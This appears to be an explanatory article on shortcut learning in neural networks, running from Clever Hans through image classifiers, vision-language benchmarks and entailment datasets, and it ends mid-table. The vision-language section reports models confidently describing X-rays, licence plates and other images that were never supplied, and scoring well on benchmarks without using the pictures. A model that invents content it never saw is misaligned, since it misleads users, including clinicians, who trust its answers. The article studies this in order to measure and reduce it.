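# Shortcut learning in neural networks: how models get answers partly or wholly right without the intended computation

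## What a shortcut is and how tests reveal it

Shortcut learning occurs when a neural network learns a rule that gives right answers on data like its training data but fails when conditions change. The network has learned a shortcut instead of the intended solution, which is the rule or procedure its designers wanted. Researchers have found shortcuts in networks that classify photographs, in language models that answer questions about a text, and in models that do arithmetic. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) described many of these cases as examples of one problem and noted that psychologists who work with animals had long faced it too, most famously with a horse.

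In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, was showing Berlin audiences a horse called Hans that answered questions by tapping a hoof. Hans seemed to add, multiply, spell, read a calendar and name musical notes, even for strangers when von Osten was away. A commission of thirteen men looked for deliberate signals that September and found none. The psychologist Carl Stumpf then began a closer investigation, and his co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments. Pfungst published the results in German in 1907 and in English in *Clever Hans* (1911).

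The decisive experiments varied whether anyone present knew the answer, which ordinary exhibitions had not done. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the questioner knew the totals for the same problems, Hans got 29 of 31. In tests with blinders, Hans was right in 2 of the 35 trials where he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 trials where he could. Pfungst eventually spotted the cue. After asking a question, the questioner bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the expected tap, the questioner's head jerked up very slightly, and Hans stopped. Pfungst then produced these movements on purpose. When a questioner asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but held still until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14.

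Two rules therefore fitted everything the audiences had seen: to work out the sum and tap the answer, or to tap until the questioner's head goes up. Both give the same number of taps when the questioner knows the answer and stands in view, so more exhibitions under those conditions would not have told them apart. Hiding the questioner, or using one who doesn't know the answer, can tell them apart, but this precaution is easy to leave out. Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, complained that too many animal studies were still passing peer review without proper controls for such cues.

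### How a network learns from examples

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters, which usually start out random. Training compares the network's output on an example with the right answer and computes a loss, a number that measures how far off the output was. An optimisation procedure then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. After many rounds, the outputs closely match the training answers.

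Nothing in this loop refers to the reasons for an answer. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) explains that the objective is only to make error small, so a network will learn any feature that helps, whether or not it is a shortcut. Designers cannot rule out unwanted features by collecting examples alone, because infinitely many functions fit any finite set of examples perfectly. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) adds that developers have only limited control over which of those functions the optimisation finds.

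Most current language models are transformers, a network design introduced in 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or short runs of digits. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds some information from earlier tokens' lists to each token's list, and a smaller network then transforms each list separately. The model uses the last token's final list to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A model that writes one digit per token therefore has to produce the 1 of 144 before either 4.

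Pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, uses a huge body of text, and the right answer at each point is the next token. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples of one task. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes fine-tuning sets of no more than a few hundred labelled examples, although the model studied, BERT, had learned in pretraining to fill in hidden words rather than continue a text. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of the International AI Safety Report, improvements in capability increasingly come from refinement after pretraining. Each new set of examples can bring its own accidental regularities.

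### Why an ordinary test cannot tell two rules apart

The usual way to check a trained network is to split the available data at random, train on one part and test on the other. This is a same-distribution test; the technical literature calls it i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". It does catch a network that has merely stored its training examples. What it estimates is the expected loss

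R(f) = E[ loss(f(x), y) ],

where f is the network's rule and the average runs over pairs of input x and right answer y drawn in the same way as the training data. Suppose two rules f and g give the same output on every input that this way of drawing can produce. Then R(f) = R(g) exactly, however wildly f and g differ elsewhere. A bigger test set estimates the shared value more precisely and does nothing to separate the rules. Training has the same blind spot, because it too measures error only on data of this sort; behaviour on other data is, as *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) argues, left open by definition.

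D'Amour and colleagues showed that models with nearly the same test score can perform differently on other kinds of images. They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the starting parameters and other chance elements of training. On the ordinary ImageNet test, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated ones. Two copies also disagreed on 51% of the pictures in ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions, compared with 25% of the ImageNet pictures from the same categories.

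This proves that the ordinary score did not determine what the network had learned, but not that any particular copy had taken a shortcut that one could name. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a worse situation, in which the shortcut raises the ordinary score. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink surgeons use to mark suspicious lesions. The ink reflects the doctor's judgement, which may rest on information that is not in the picture, so a network that ignored the ink would score worse on the same-distribution test.

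### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into nested sets, which they illustrate with the toy problem of telling small pictures of stars from small pictures of moons. The outermost set contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as answering "star" whenever the picture contains a white pixel, since pictures of both shapes do. The next set contains the rules that fit the training pictures, and the set inside that contains the rules that also pass a same-distribution test. The innermost set contains the intended solution, which here is to go by shape. Shortcuts are the rules that pass the same-distribution test but are not the intended solution.

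In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The stars were also larger. So at least three rules pass the same-distribution test: go by shape, count the white pixels, or go by location. The experimenters trained a plain three-layer network, which did very well on new pictures laid out in the same way. When they tested it on pictures in which position no longer went with category, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to go by location.

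A person would hardly call the location rule the easy one. Knowing only that a shape is on the left, or only that it is at the top, gives no hint of the category, so the network had to combine the two. But which rule is easy depends on the network as well as on the data. This network was fully connected, with a separate weight for every pixel, so the positions of the white pixels were directly available to it, while a star moved to another corner produced a quite different set of inputs. A convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole picture, would by design not have taken this shortcut.

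The second batch of pictures was a shifted test, one whose examples differ systematically from the training examples (out-of-distribution, or o.o.d., in the literature). Pfungst's trials with unknown totals were also shifted tests. Other examples are photographs of cows on a beach, for a classifier whose training photographs showed cows only on grass, and X-rays from a hospital that supplied no training data.

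A shortcut is easy to confuse with overfitting and memorising, which can also give right answers without the intended solution. An overfitted rule matches the training examples but fails on new ones from the same source, so an ordinary test exposes it. Memorising is the extreme case, and large image networks can reach zero training error this way even on random labels, where there is no rule to find. The distinction between memorising and a shortcut is not sharp, because whether memorising fails depends on whether the test questions are really new. Geirhos and colleagues count it as a shortcut when a student learns a history chapter by rote and does well in a multiple-choice exam on it. An open-ended question would expose the student, just as a new example exposes a network that has only stored its training set.

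A partial rule is another kind of shortcut, one that is always true but determines only part of the answer. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, so any number ending in 7 times any number ending in 8 ends in 6. This holds under any change of conditions, so a shifted test may not catch a model that relies on it. The rule doesn't determine the other digits, and whether a test reveals that gap depends on whether it scores the whole answer or gives credit for each digit.

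### Choosing the shift

A shifted test can expose one shortcut and miss another. If the experimenters had varied only the size of the stars and moons and left them in their usual corners, the rule that counts white pixels would have failed, but the rule that goes by location would still have passed. Real benchmarks can have this weakness. *Spawrious* (2023) points out that several well-known collections change the test data without reversing the correlation found in training; one collection of satellite images, for example, tests on pictures taken some years after the training pictures. A network can pass such a test while still using its shortcut. It can also do badly for reasons unrelated to a shortcut, because the test pictures may simply be harder.

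Geirhos and colleagues say a good shifted test should differ clearly from the training data, have a well-defined right answer, and be difficult for most current models. White noise meets the first condition but not the second, because it contains nothing to recognise. The third condition is advice on how to use limited research time, since a test that every current model passes may still be a good one.

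The most informative design sets the suspected cue against the task. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) does this for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. In training, task A always comes with an irrelevant visual cue A, and task B with cue B. The test swaps the cues, so the robot gets the instruction for task A with cue B present, and vice versa. The experimenters measure successes and also a shortcut rate, the percentage of all swapped trials in which the robot attempts the task that goes with the cue. A robot that fails only because the scene is unfamiliar does not raise this rate. Pfungst's experiments included both removing the cue and setting it against the task. The blinders showed that Hans needed to see the questioner, but only the wrong totals that Pfungst produced at will showed how Hans used what he saw.

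### Who decides what was intended

All of this assumes that someone knows what the network should have learned, and that assumption is open to objection. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the choice of intended solution depends on the observer. For example, nothing in the star and moon pictures makes shape a more correct rule than location.

Bell and Wang surveyed 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations, links between an input feature and the answer that hold in the data but not in general. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, but only 12 of the papers used that criterion. The others objected to a correlation because it failed to generalise (44%), was irrelevant to the task (36%), did harm (28%) or was not what a human would use (18%), and some gave several of these reasons. A correlation can be spurious by one criterion and not by another. High tides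 coincide with bright nights because the moon affects both. Neither causes the other, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is stable and useful for prediction. Relevance also depends on how the task is defined. In ImageNet, a photograph of an angler holding up a tench has the label "tench", and the angler is irrelevant only because someone chose that label.

Once the designers have said which feature a network should use, a shifted test can measure whether it does, by counting the network's answers on cases where that feature and a rival disagree. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) note that the field still has no single formal definition of a shortcut, and they offer a score of this kind. For example, a network might have to say whether a handwritten digit, coloured red or green, is below 5.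 S₁ is calculated on pairs of pictures in the same digit class (below 5, or 5 and above) but with different colours. It is the share of pairs to which the network gives the same answer minus the share that truly have the same answer. S₂ is the same difference for pairs with the same colour but in different digit classes. The shortcut bias is (S₂ − S₁)/2. A network that goes purely by colour gives different answers within every pair of the first kind, so S₁ = 0 − 1 = −1, and the same answer within every pair of the second, so S₂ = 1 − 0 = 1, which gives a bias of 1. A network that goes purely by the digit has a bias of 0.

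This works well as a measure of reliance on a named feature, but it is too broad as a definition of a shortcut. Li and colleagues prove that, given a feature that fully determines the right answer, any network with accuracy strictly between 0 and 1 has some shortcut feature relative to that feature. An ordinary mistake is therefore enough to establish that a shortcut exists.

The reply also doesn't answer the whole objection. Bell and Wang observe that no rule can generalise to every possible distribution, because every correlation breaks in some distribution. Somebody still has to choose the shift, and whether a classifier should cope with photographs from another city or from another continent depends on what it is for. The test makes the consequences of that choice measurable, so people who disagree about the choice can still agree on the results. Arithmetic leaves less to decide, because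 every pair of whole numbers has exactly one product, however long the numbers are or rare in training, and a shifted test should accept only that answer. But long multiplication is only one of several procedures that always give the right product.

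## Image models that read the background, the texture or only the question

The experimenters planted the shortcut in the star and moon pictures, but ordinary photographs contain unplanned regularities. Three studies published in 2018 examined how much image classifiers depended on them.

### Animals at unfamiliar sites

Biologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. Pictures from one site have nearly the same background, so a network can do well there partly by learning which animals usually turn up. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used 57,868 such pictures from 20 sites in the American Southwest. They trained a convolutional network on pictures from ten sites, then tested it on pictures from the same sites on other days and from nine sites not used in training. The network named the wrong animal in 19%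 of the pictures from familiar sites and 41% of those from new ones. The mix of species was similar in both tests, so it probably doesn't explain the gap.

A second experiment suggests that reliance on the animals' usual background may not explain the whole gap. Beery and colleagues cropped every picture to a box around the animal, which removed most of the background, and trained the network again. The error rates fell to 8% at familiar sites and 20% at new ones. This narrowed the gap from 22 percentage points to about 11, but the network still made errors more than twice as often at new sites. New sites also differ in lighting, type of camera and the angle from which animals appear, and the network may have come to depend on any of these. Isolating the effect of the background would have required pasting animals from one site onto the scenery of another.

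The example of the cow on the beach comes from the same paper. A commercial tagging service labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with 99% confidence, but its top five labels for two pictures of cows by the sea did not include the word. The paper uses these three pictures only as an illustration, and they are weak evidence on their own. *WildIng* (2026) still uses the camera-trap data, pairing it with photographs from the Serengeti to test recognition across regions.

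### Pneumonia and the hospital that took the X-ray

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, came closer to identifying a cause because they could vary the spurious correlation itself. They trained a convolutional network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), and kept X-rays from a group of Indiana hospitals to test it on data from a different source. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too unstable to move, and the software that labeled its X-rays from radiologists' reports also counted more of the doubtful cases as pneumonia.

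The study measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the two training hospitals combined and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the X-rays, gives 0.861 on the same combined test. This works because about 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other X-rays came from NIH.

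Knowing which hospital an X-ray came from doesn't help when all the X-rays come from the same one. In that case, the network trained on both hospitals scored 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH), almost the same as networks trained on each hospital alone, which scored 0.802 and 0.750. So pooling the data had not made the network better at finding pneumonia among one hospital's patients, and the jump to 0.931 came from telling the hospitals apart. A separate network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two hospitals. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have removed the problem, because most regions of a typical NIH picture were enough on their own to identify its source.

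Zech and colleagues then drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5% had pneumonia overall, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When the rate was 5% at both, the AUC was 0.739 on the combined test and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC was 0.899 on the combined test and 0.641 in Indiana. Strengthening the correlation between hospital and pneumonia raised the combined score but made the network worse at detecting pneumonia in Indiana. This is much better evidence of a shortcut than a drop in accuracy at a new site alone.

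The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia; the 95% confidence interval around 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730. Pooling the original data did not clearly hurt performance in Indiana, where the pooled network scored 0.815 and the networks trained on one hospital scored 0.725 and 0.756. But the shortcut made 0.931 a badly misleading forecast of the pooled network's score there.

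### The cat with elephant skin

An elephant's skin is part of the elephant, unlike a hospital's token, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. Recognizing elephants by their skin therefore counts as a shortcut only if the network's designers wanted it to use shape, as people mostly do. Many researchers thought that convolutional networks already used shape, by combining edges into parts and parts into whole objects. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested that belief in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018).

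The researchers first gave people and networks silhouettes and line drawings, which have little or no texture, and the networks did much worse than the people. But a network trained on photographs may fail on line drawings just because it was never trained on them. For their cue-conflict test, the researchers therefore made images that still resembled photographs but whose shape and texture indicated different categories. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to combine photographs of objects with photographs of textures into 1,280 hybrids in 16 categories. All four networks in the study had classified the original photographs correctly. One hybrid was a cat with elephant skin, which ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, labelled "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence.

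The score is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either cue:

shape share = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

The shape share was 95.9% for people, who saw each picture for a fraction of a second, and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the networks, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted the whole of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category, and trained a new ResNet-50 on these pictures. Its shape share was 81%, so the preference for texture was not built into the network's design. The new network classified 60.2% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 76.1% for the standard one. Training on both kinds of picture and then fine-tuning on the ordinary ones removed this loss, bringing accuracy to 76.7%.

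The formula leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%, although the first can hardly use the pictures. When they let convolutional networks choose from all the ImageNet labels for the 1,280 hybrids, an average of 4% of answers matched the shape and 21% matched the texture, so about three quarters matched neither. People also disagreed a great deal about which texture they were seeing. A preference calculated from the quarter of answers that matched a cue may be a poor guide to how a network handles an ordinary photograph.

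### Removing one feature at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raised other objections to the hybrids. The repainting carried over colour and bits of outline along with the texture. It also covered the background, so the texture cue filled the whole picture while the shape cue filled only part of it. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

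They instead weakened one feature and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted overall shape by cutting a photograph into a 3×3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6×6 grid also breaks up local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the photograph to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the same photographs, and this time the people chose from written category names. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. CLIP is a model trained to match pictures with their captions.

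| Feature weakened | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shape | 97% | 83% | 94% | 96% |
| Local shape | 76% | 28% | 62% | 76% |
| Texture | 98% | 80% | 87% | 95% |
| Colour | 100% | 92% | 95% | 98% |

ResNet-50 with basic training, the closest match to the networks of 2018, lost a fifth of its accuracy without texture and nearly three quarters without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks have no inherent bias towards texture and rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance considerably.

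The treatments differ in strength, which makes comparisons between rows less reliable. In the study's measurements, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. This may explain part of the difference between 80% and 28%. Shuffling also creates a grid of false edges, which could confuse a network for reasons unrelated to the object's shape. Comparisons within a row are safer because people and networks saw the same altered pictures. In every row, the older ResNet-50 lost more than people did.

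Cue conflict measures which feature a network follows when two disagree, while suppression measures how much its accuracy depends on having a feature. A network could follow texture whenever texture and shape conflict and still lose little accuracy without texture, because in an ordinary photograph the shape gives the same answer. The 2025 results are therefore compatible with the elephant-cat result, but they undermine the broader claim, common after 2018, that convolutional networks recognise objects mainly by texture.

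Kim and colleagues criticise both methods and propose using some pictures in which only the shape is recognisable and others in which only the texture is. Convolutional networks named 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures. But the shapes came from categories such as clocks and hourglasses, and the textures from categories such as strawberries and brain coral, so these averages don't show which cue a network would favour for the same object.

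In the suppression study, Burgert and colleagues found that a network's reliance on shape, colour and texture varied with the kind of image. They trained the same ResNet-50 design on five collections each of ordinary photographs, medical images and satellite or aerial images. Networks trained on ordinary photographs depended most on shape. Those trained on medical images depended more on colour than the others did, except on chest X-rays, which have no colour to remove. Those trained on satellite or aerial images depended most on texture. It would be odd to call this a shortcut, because fields and residential districts often have no characteristic outline and are identified largely by their texture.

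### Answers without any picture

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and answers in text. Researchers usually measure how well it understands images with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions about images. A model can take a more drastic shortcut on these benchmarks by ignoring the image and answering from the question alone. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Mirage* by asking the questions without the images.

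In one experiment, Asadi and colleagues sent models 200 open-ended questions about images, such as a request to name the type of fracture visible in an X-ray, without attaching an image or mentioning that it was missing. GPT-5 judged whether each answer acknowledged the missing image or expressed doubt. On average, the models confidently described non-existent images more than 60% of the time. For example, when asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini-3-Pro gave a Texas plate number. The researchers call such an answer a mirage. When they added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most of the models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time.

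A second experiment measured the accuracy of four leading models of 2025 (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro) on six benchmarks, with and without the pictures or video frames, under the same instructions. For the multiple-choice medical and academic sets, the instructions required the model to select exactly one answer, so it could not decline without disobeying. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the pictures, with a range of 60% to 99% across individual benchmarks.

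These percentages include lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions about radiology images. A model that scored 70% with the pictures and 50% by guessing without them would keep 71% of its accuracy. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with four options each, GPT-5.1 scored 76% with pictures and 48% without, so it kept 63%. If only accuracy above the 25% expected from random guessing is counted, it kept about 45%. That is still a lot, particularly since MMMU-Pro had already been filtered to remove questions that text-only models could solve.

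When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that a question's image had been removed and asked for its best guess and a reason, it did worse on all three benchmarks they tried than when they removed the image without saying so. In MMMU-Pro, accuracy was lower with the notice in 23 of 30 subject areas, higher in 5 and the same in 2. They suggest that the model works differently when it proceeds as if an image were there, using patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when openly guessing. But they did not examine the model's internal workings, and the extra instruction might just have made it more cautious. People who build benchmarks often ask a model to guess without the image to find questions that don't need one. Under either explanation, this check will miss some of those questions.

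### A flawed benchmark or a flawed model

Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters that cannot process images, to answer questions about chest X-rays. They trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On held-out test questions, it beat every leading vision-language model in the comparison and outperformed the radiologists by more than 10% on average.

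The way ReXVQA was built suggests how this was possible. Pal, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ReXVQA*, had GPT-4o write four-option questions from radiologists' written reports, and more than a third of the questions concern findings that are absent. The checks covered format, clinical accuracy and whether a question fitted its X-ray, but a question can pass all of these even if its wording or its wrong options reveal the answer. Asadi and colleagues did not identify the cues their model used. The human scores were also modest. The "radiologists" were three residents, doctors still in specialist training, who had read 200 cases for Pal and colleagues, and the best of them scored 77.27%. Unlike the model, the residents had not practised on 100,000 questions in the same style.

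The text-only model's score proves that the benchmark is flawed, because a high score on it is no evidence that a model can read an X-ray. A vision-language model with the same score may or may not have used the X-ray, because a question that can be answered from its text can also be answered from the picture. A model would be flawed if it ignored a picture that was present and needed, or described one that was absent.

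To compare models on questions that need the picture, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without it. This removed about three quarters of each of three benchmarks. That figure overstates how many questions can be answered without the picture by means other than luck, since if three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 58% of the questions. With pictures, GPT-5.1 answered 67.1% of the remaining MMMU-Pro questions correctly. It had got none of these right without pictures, so it was clearly using them. On the remaining questions from MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with up to five options, it scored 15.4%, no better than chance.

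A better benchmark does not necessarily fix the model. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025) introduced a set of questions about CT and MRI scans. Without the scans, models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell to the 25% expected from chance, but the models rarely acknowledged that the scans were missing and kept offering plausible guesses. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) found that 14 vision-language models did the same at rates of 57% to 75% on 19,004 samples from ten fields.

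It is harder to show that a model ignored a picture it did receive. *Mirage Probes* (2026) explains that the output alone cannot reveal this, so the study compares a model's answers to the same question with and without the picture. Matching answers are only indirect evidence, because the text and the picture may support the same conclusion.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to the training loss. Let Q be the question, V the picture and A the answer. The best model that ignores the picture has a higher loss than the best model that uses it, and the difference is exactly

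H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q).

Here H(A | Q) is the average uncertainty about the answer given the question, and H(A | Q, V) is the average uncertainty given both the question and the picture. The difference, called conditional mutual information, is how much the picture reduces the uncertainty. If the wording of the questions nearly always determines the answer, this quantity is close to zero, and training barely favours the model that uses the picture. Ordinary training data also contains no blank or mismatched pictures, so the loss never penalises a confident answer to one.

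Ahmed and colleagues first trained models to match questions with the right pictures. They then paired each training question in turn with its own picture, a blank one, a wrong picture of the same kind and a wrong picture of another kind, and trained the models to decline in the last three cases. Across ten models, some trained more than once, the rate of mirages on blank and wrong pictures fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Blank pictures no longer produced any, and most of the remaining mirages came from wrong pictures of the same kind, where a model has to use the details to detect the mismatch. However, the models sometimes declined when the picture was the right one. In four training runs of the same model that differed only in the random seed, this happened on 3.5% to 25% of the valid pictures.

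## Language models that answer from surface cues

A language model can ignore half of a text, just as a vision-language model can ignore a picture. Researchers first measured this on a task called entailment, or natural language inference. Given sentence A, the model must say whether sentence B is certainly true (entailment), certainly false (contradiction) or possibly true (neutral). If A is "Two dogs are running through a field," then "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral. Doing the task as intended requires reading A.

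### Guessing from sentence B alone

For the two main collections, SNLI and MultiNLI, crowd workers each received a sentence A and wrote one sentence B for each of the three labels. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in sentence B alone. It chose the right label for 67.0% of the SNLI test questions, and for 53.9% and 52.3% on the two MultiNLI test sets. Always choosing the most common label scores about 35%.

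The workers' writing habits had revealed the labels. To write a contradiction, many used a negation such as "nobody" or "no", or said that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. To write a sentence that followed, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". Neutral sentences tended to be longer, because workers often added a reason or a purpose. The sentences about the two dogs come from the instructions for SNLI, which may therefore have suggested "animals" and "outdoors" to the workers.

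To see whether full models also relied on these cues, Gururangan and colleagues split the test questions by whether the B-only classifier got them right. On SNLI, the best of three full models scored 93.4% on the questions the classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong. The gap suggests that the cues helped a lot. But a model using only the classifier's cues would have failed nearly every question the classifier got wrong, so the 72.7% is also evidence that the full model used information from sentence A.

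Other collections had the same problem. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019) describes work by Poliak and colleagues, who found that B-only models scored higher than always guessing the most common label on six of ten entailment datasets. Deleting the easy questions does not solve the problem. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction that contains "no" makes the word a sign of the other two labels. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced questions that people had written to make current models fail, and B-only models did poorly on them. But on questions from the later rounds of writing, RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, did little better with both sentences than with B alone.

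### Word overlap

A model can also take a shortcut even when it reads both sentences. If A is "The judge was paid by the actor" and B is "The actor paid the judge", then B follows from A. A model could get this right by understanding who paid whom, or by answering "entailment" whenever all the words of B appear in A. The word-matching rule gives the same answer when A is "The actor was paid by the judge", which is wrong because the judge paid the actor in that case.

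*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) reports that 2,158 MultiNLI training examples support the overlap rule and 261 contradict it. The 261 are weak evidence against the rule. In 133 of them, A has a negation that B lacks, so a model could fit those examples by keeping the rule and adding a crude exception for negation.

They then built a shifted test called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates. In every pair, all the words of B appear in A, but B follows from A in only half of the pairs. Four models trained on MultiNLI were nearly always right when B followed. When it didn't, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, compared with 50% for random guessing. BERT did better than the others on some kinds of pair, but it scored 0% on pairs like "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". If the sentences had only confused the models, accuracy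 would have been closer to 50%, so scores this low suggest that the models were following a specific wrong rule. Crowd workers also found HANS hard, but their accuracy was similar in both cases, at 75% when B followed and 77% when it didn't.

McCoy and colleagues mostly blamed the training data. Other experiments had shown that BERT could tell subjects from objects, but training on MultiNLI did little to make it use that distinction. When they added 30,000 examples built like those in HANS, equal to about 8% of the original training set, BERT did very well on HANS and no worse on MultiNLI. But adding examples could also create a new shortcut. In one run, they left out the passive sentences where B follows but kept those where it does not. BERT then got 0% on the missing kind, probably because it had learned that a passive in A means "does not follow".

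### Arguments and the word "not"

Researchers can use counterexamples to expose a model's reliance on a cue, or they can make the cue useless by balancing the data so that it appears equally often with right and wrong answers. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, could balance a cue almost perfectly because of their task's structure. Each problem gives a claim, a reason and two possible warrants, which are unstated assumptions that could link the reason to the claim. In one problem, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The wrong one is that they all do, which would make the reason support the opposite claim.

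After fine-tuning on only 1,210 problems, BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below the average for untrained people. Niven and Kao found that the word "not" was a useful cue. It appeared in exactly one of the two warrants in 64% of the problems, and in those problems the warrant with "not" was right 61% of the time. When they gave BERT the warrants without the claim or the reason, its best run still scored 71%.

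They then added a copy of each test problem with the claim negated. The copy keeps the same two warrants, but the other one is now right. A model that uses only the warrants must choose the same one both times, so it gets exactly one of the two problems right and scores 50%. BERT, trained as before on the original kind of problem, averaged 50% and reached 53% at best.

Niven and Kao also argue that cues account for all of the original 77%: 71 points from the warrants, four more when BERT was also given the reason, and two more when it was given the claim instead. The mirrored problems are much better evidence than this sum, which is unreliable because it uses the best run in each condition. The median run did worse with the reason or the claim added than with the warrants alone.

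### A logic problem that BERT could represent

In all these cases people had written the misleading cues into the data, so cleaner data might remove them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, using program-generated logic problems with fixed wording and no need for outside knowledge.

A problem consists of facts, rules and a query. For example, the facts might be that Alice is happy and tall. The rules are "if happy and tall, then kind" and "if kind, then busy", and the query is whether Alice is busy. The meanings of the adjectives don't matter. A standard procedure called forward chaining always gives the right answer. It looks for rules whose conditions are all established, adds their conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. Here the first round adds "kind" and the second adds "busy", so the query is provable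 in two steps. The problems in the study had 5 to 30 adjectives and up to 120 rules, each with one to three conditions, and required up to six steps.

Zhang and colleagues proved that BERT can represent this procedure. They set the parameters by hand so that the first layer sorts the text into facts, rules and query, and each later layer performs one round of forward chaining. With n layers, the network solves every problem that needs at most n − 2 steps. They built the 12-layer version, and it was 100% accurate on problems of up to ten steps. If a trained BERT failed on these problems, the reason could not be a lack of capacity.

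They trained BERT in the ordinary way, on problems sampled by two methods. The rules-first method picks facts and rules at random, then works out whether the query is provable. The labels-first method randomly chooses which adjectives will be true, then picks facts and rules consistent with those choices. Either method can produce any problem in the space, and forward chaining solves them all. The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent by the number of steps required. The test problems in the last row came from a slightly altered labels-first method that allows more alternative proofs.

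| Training problems | Test problems | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules-first | Labels-first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
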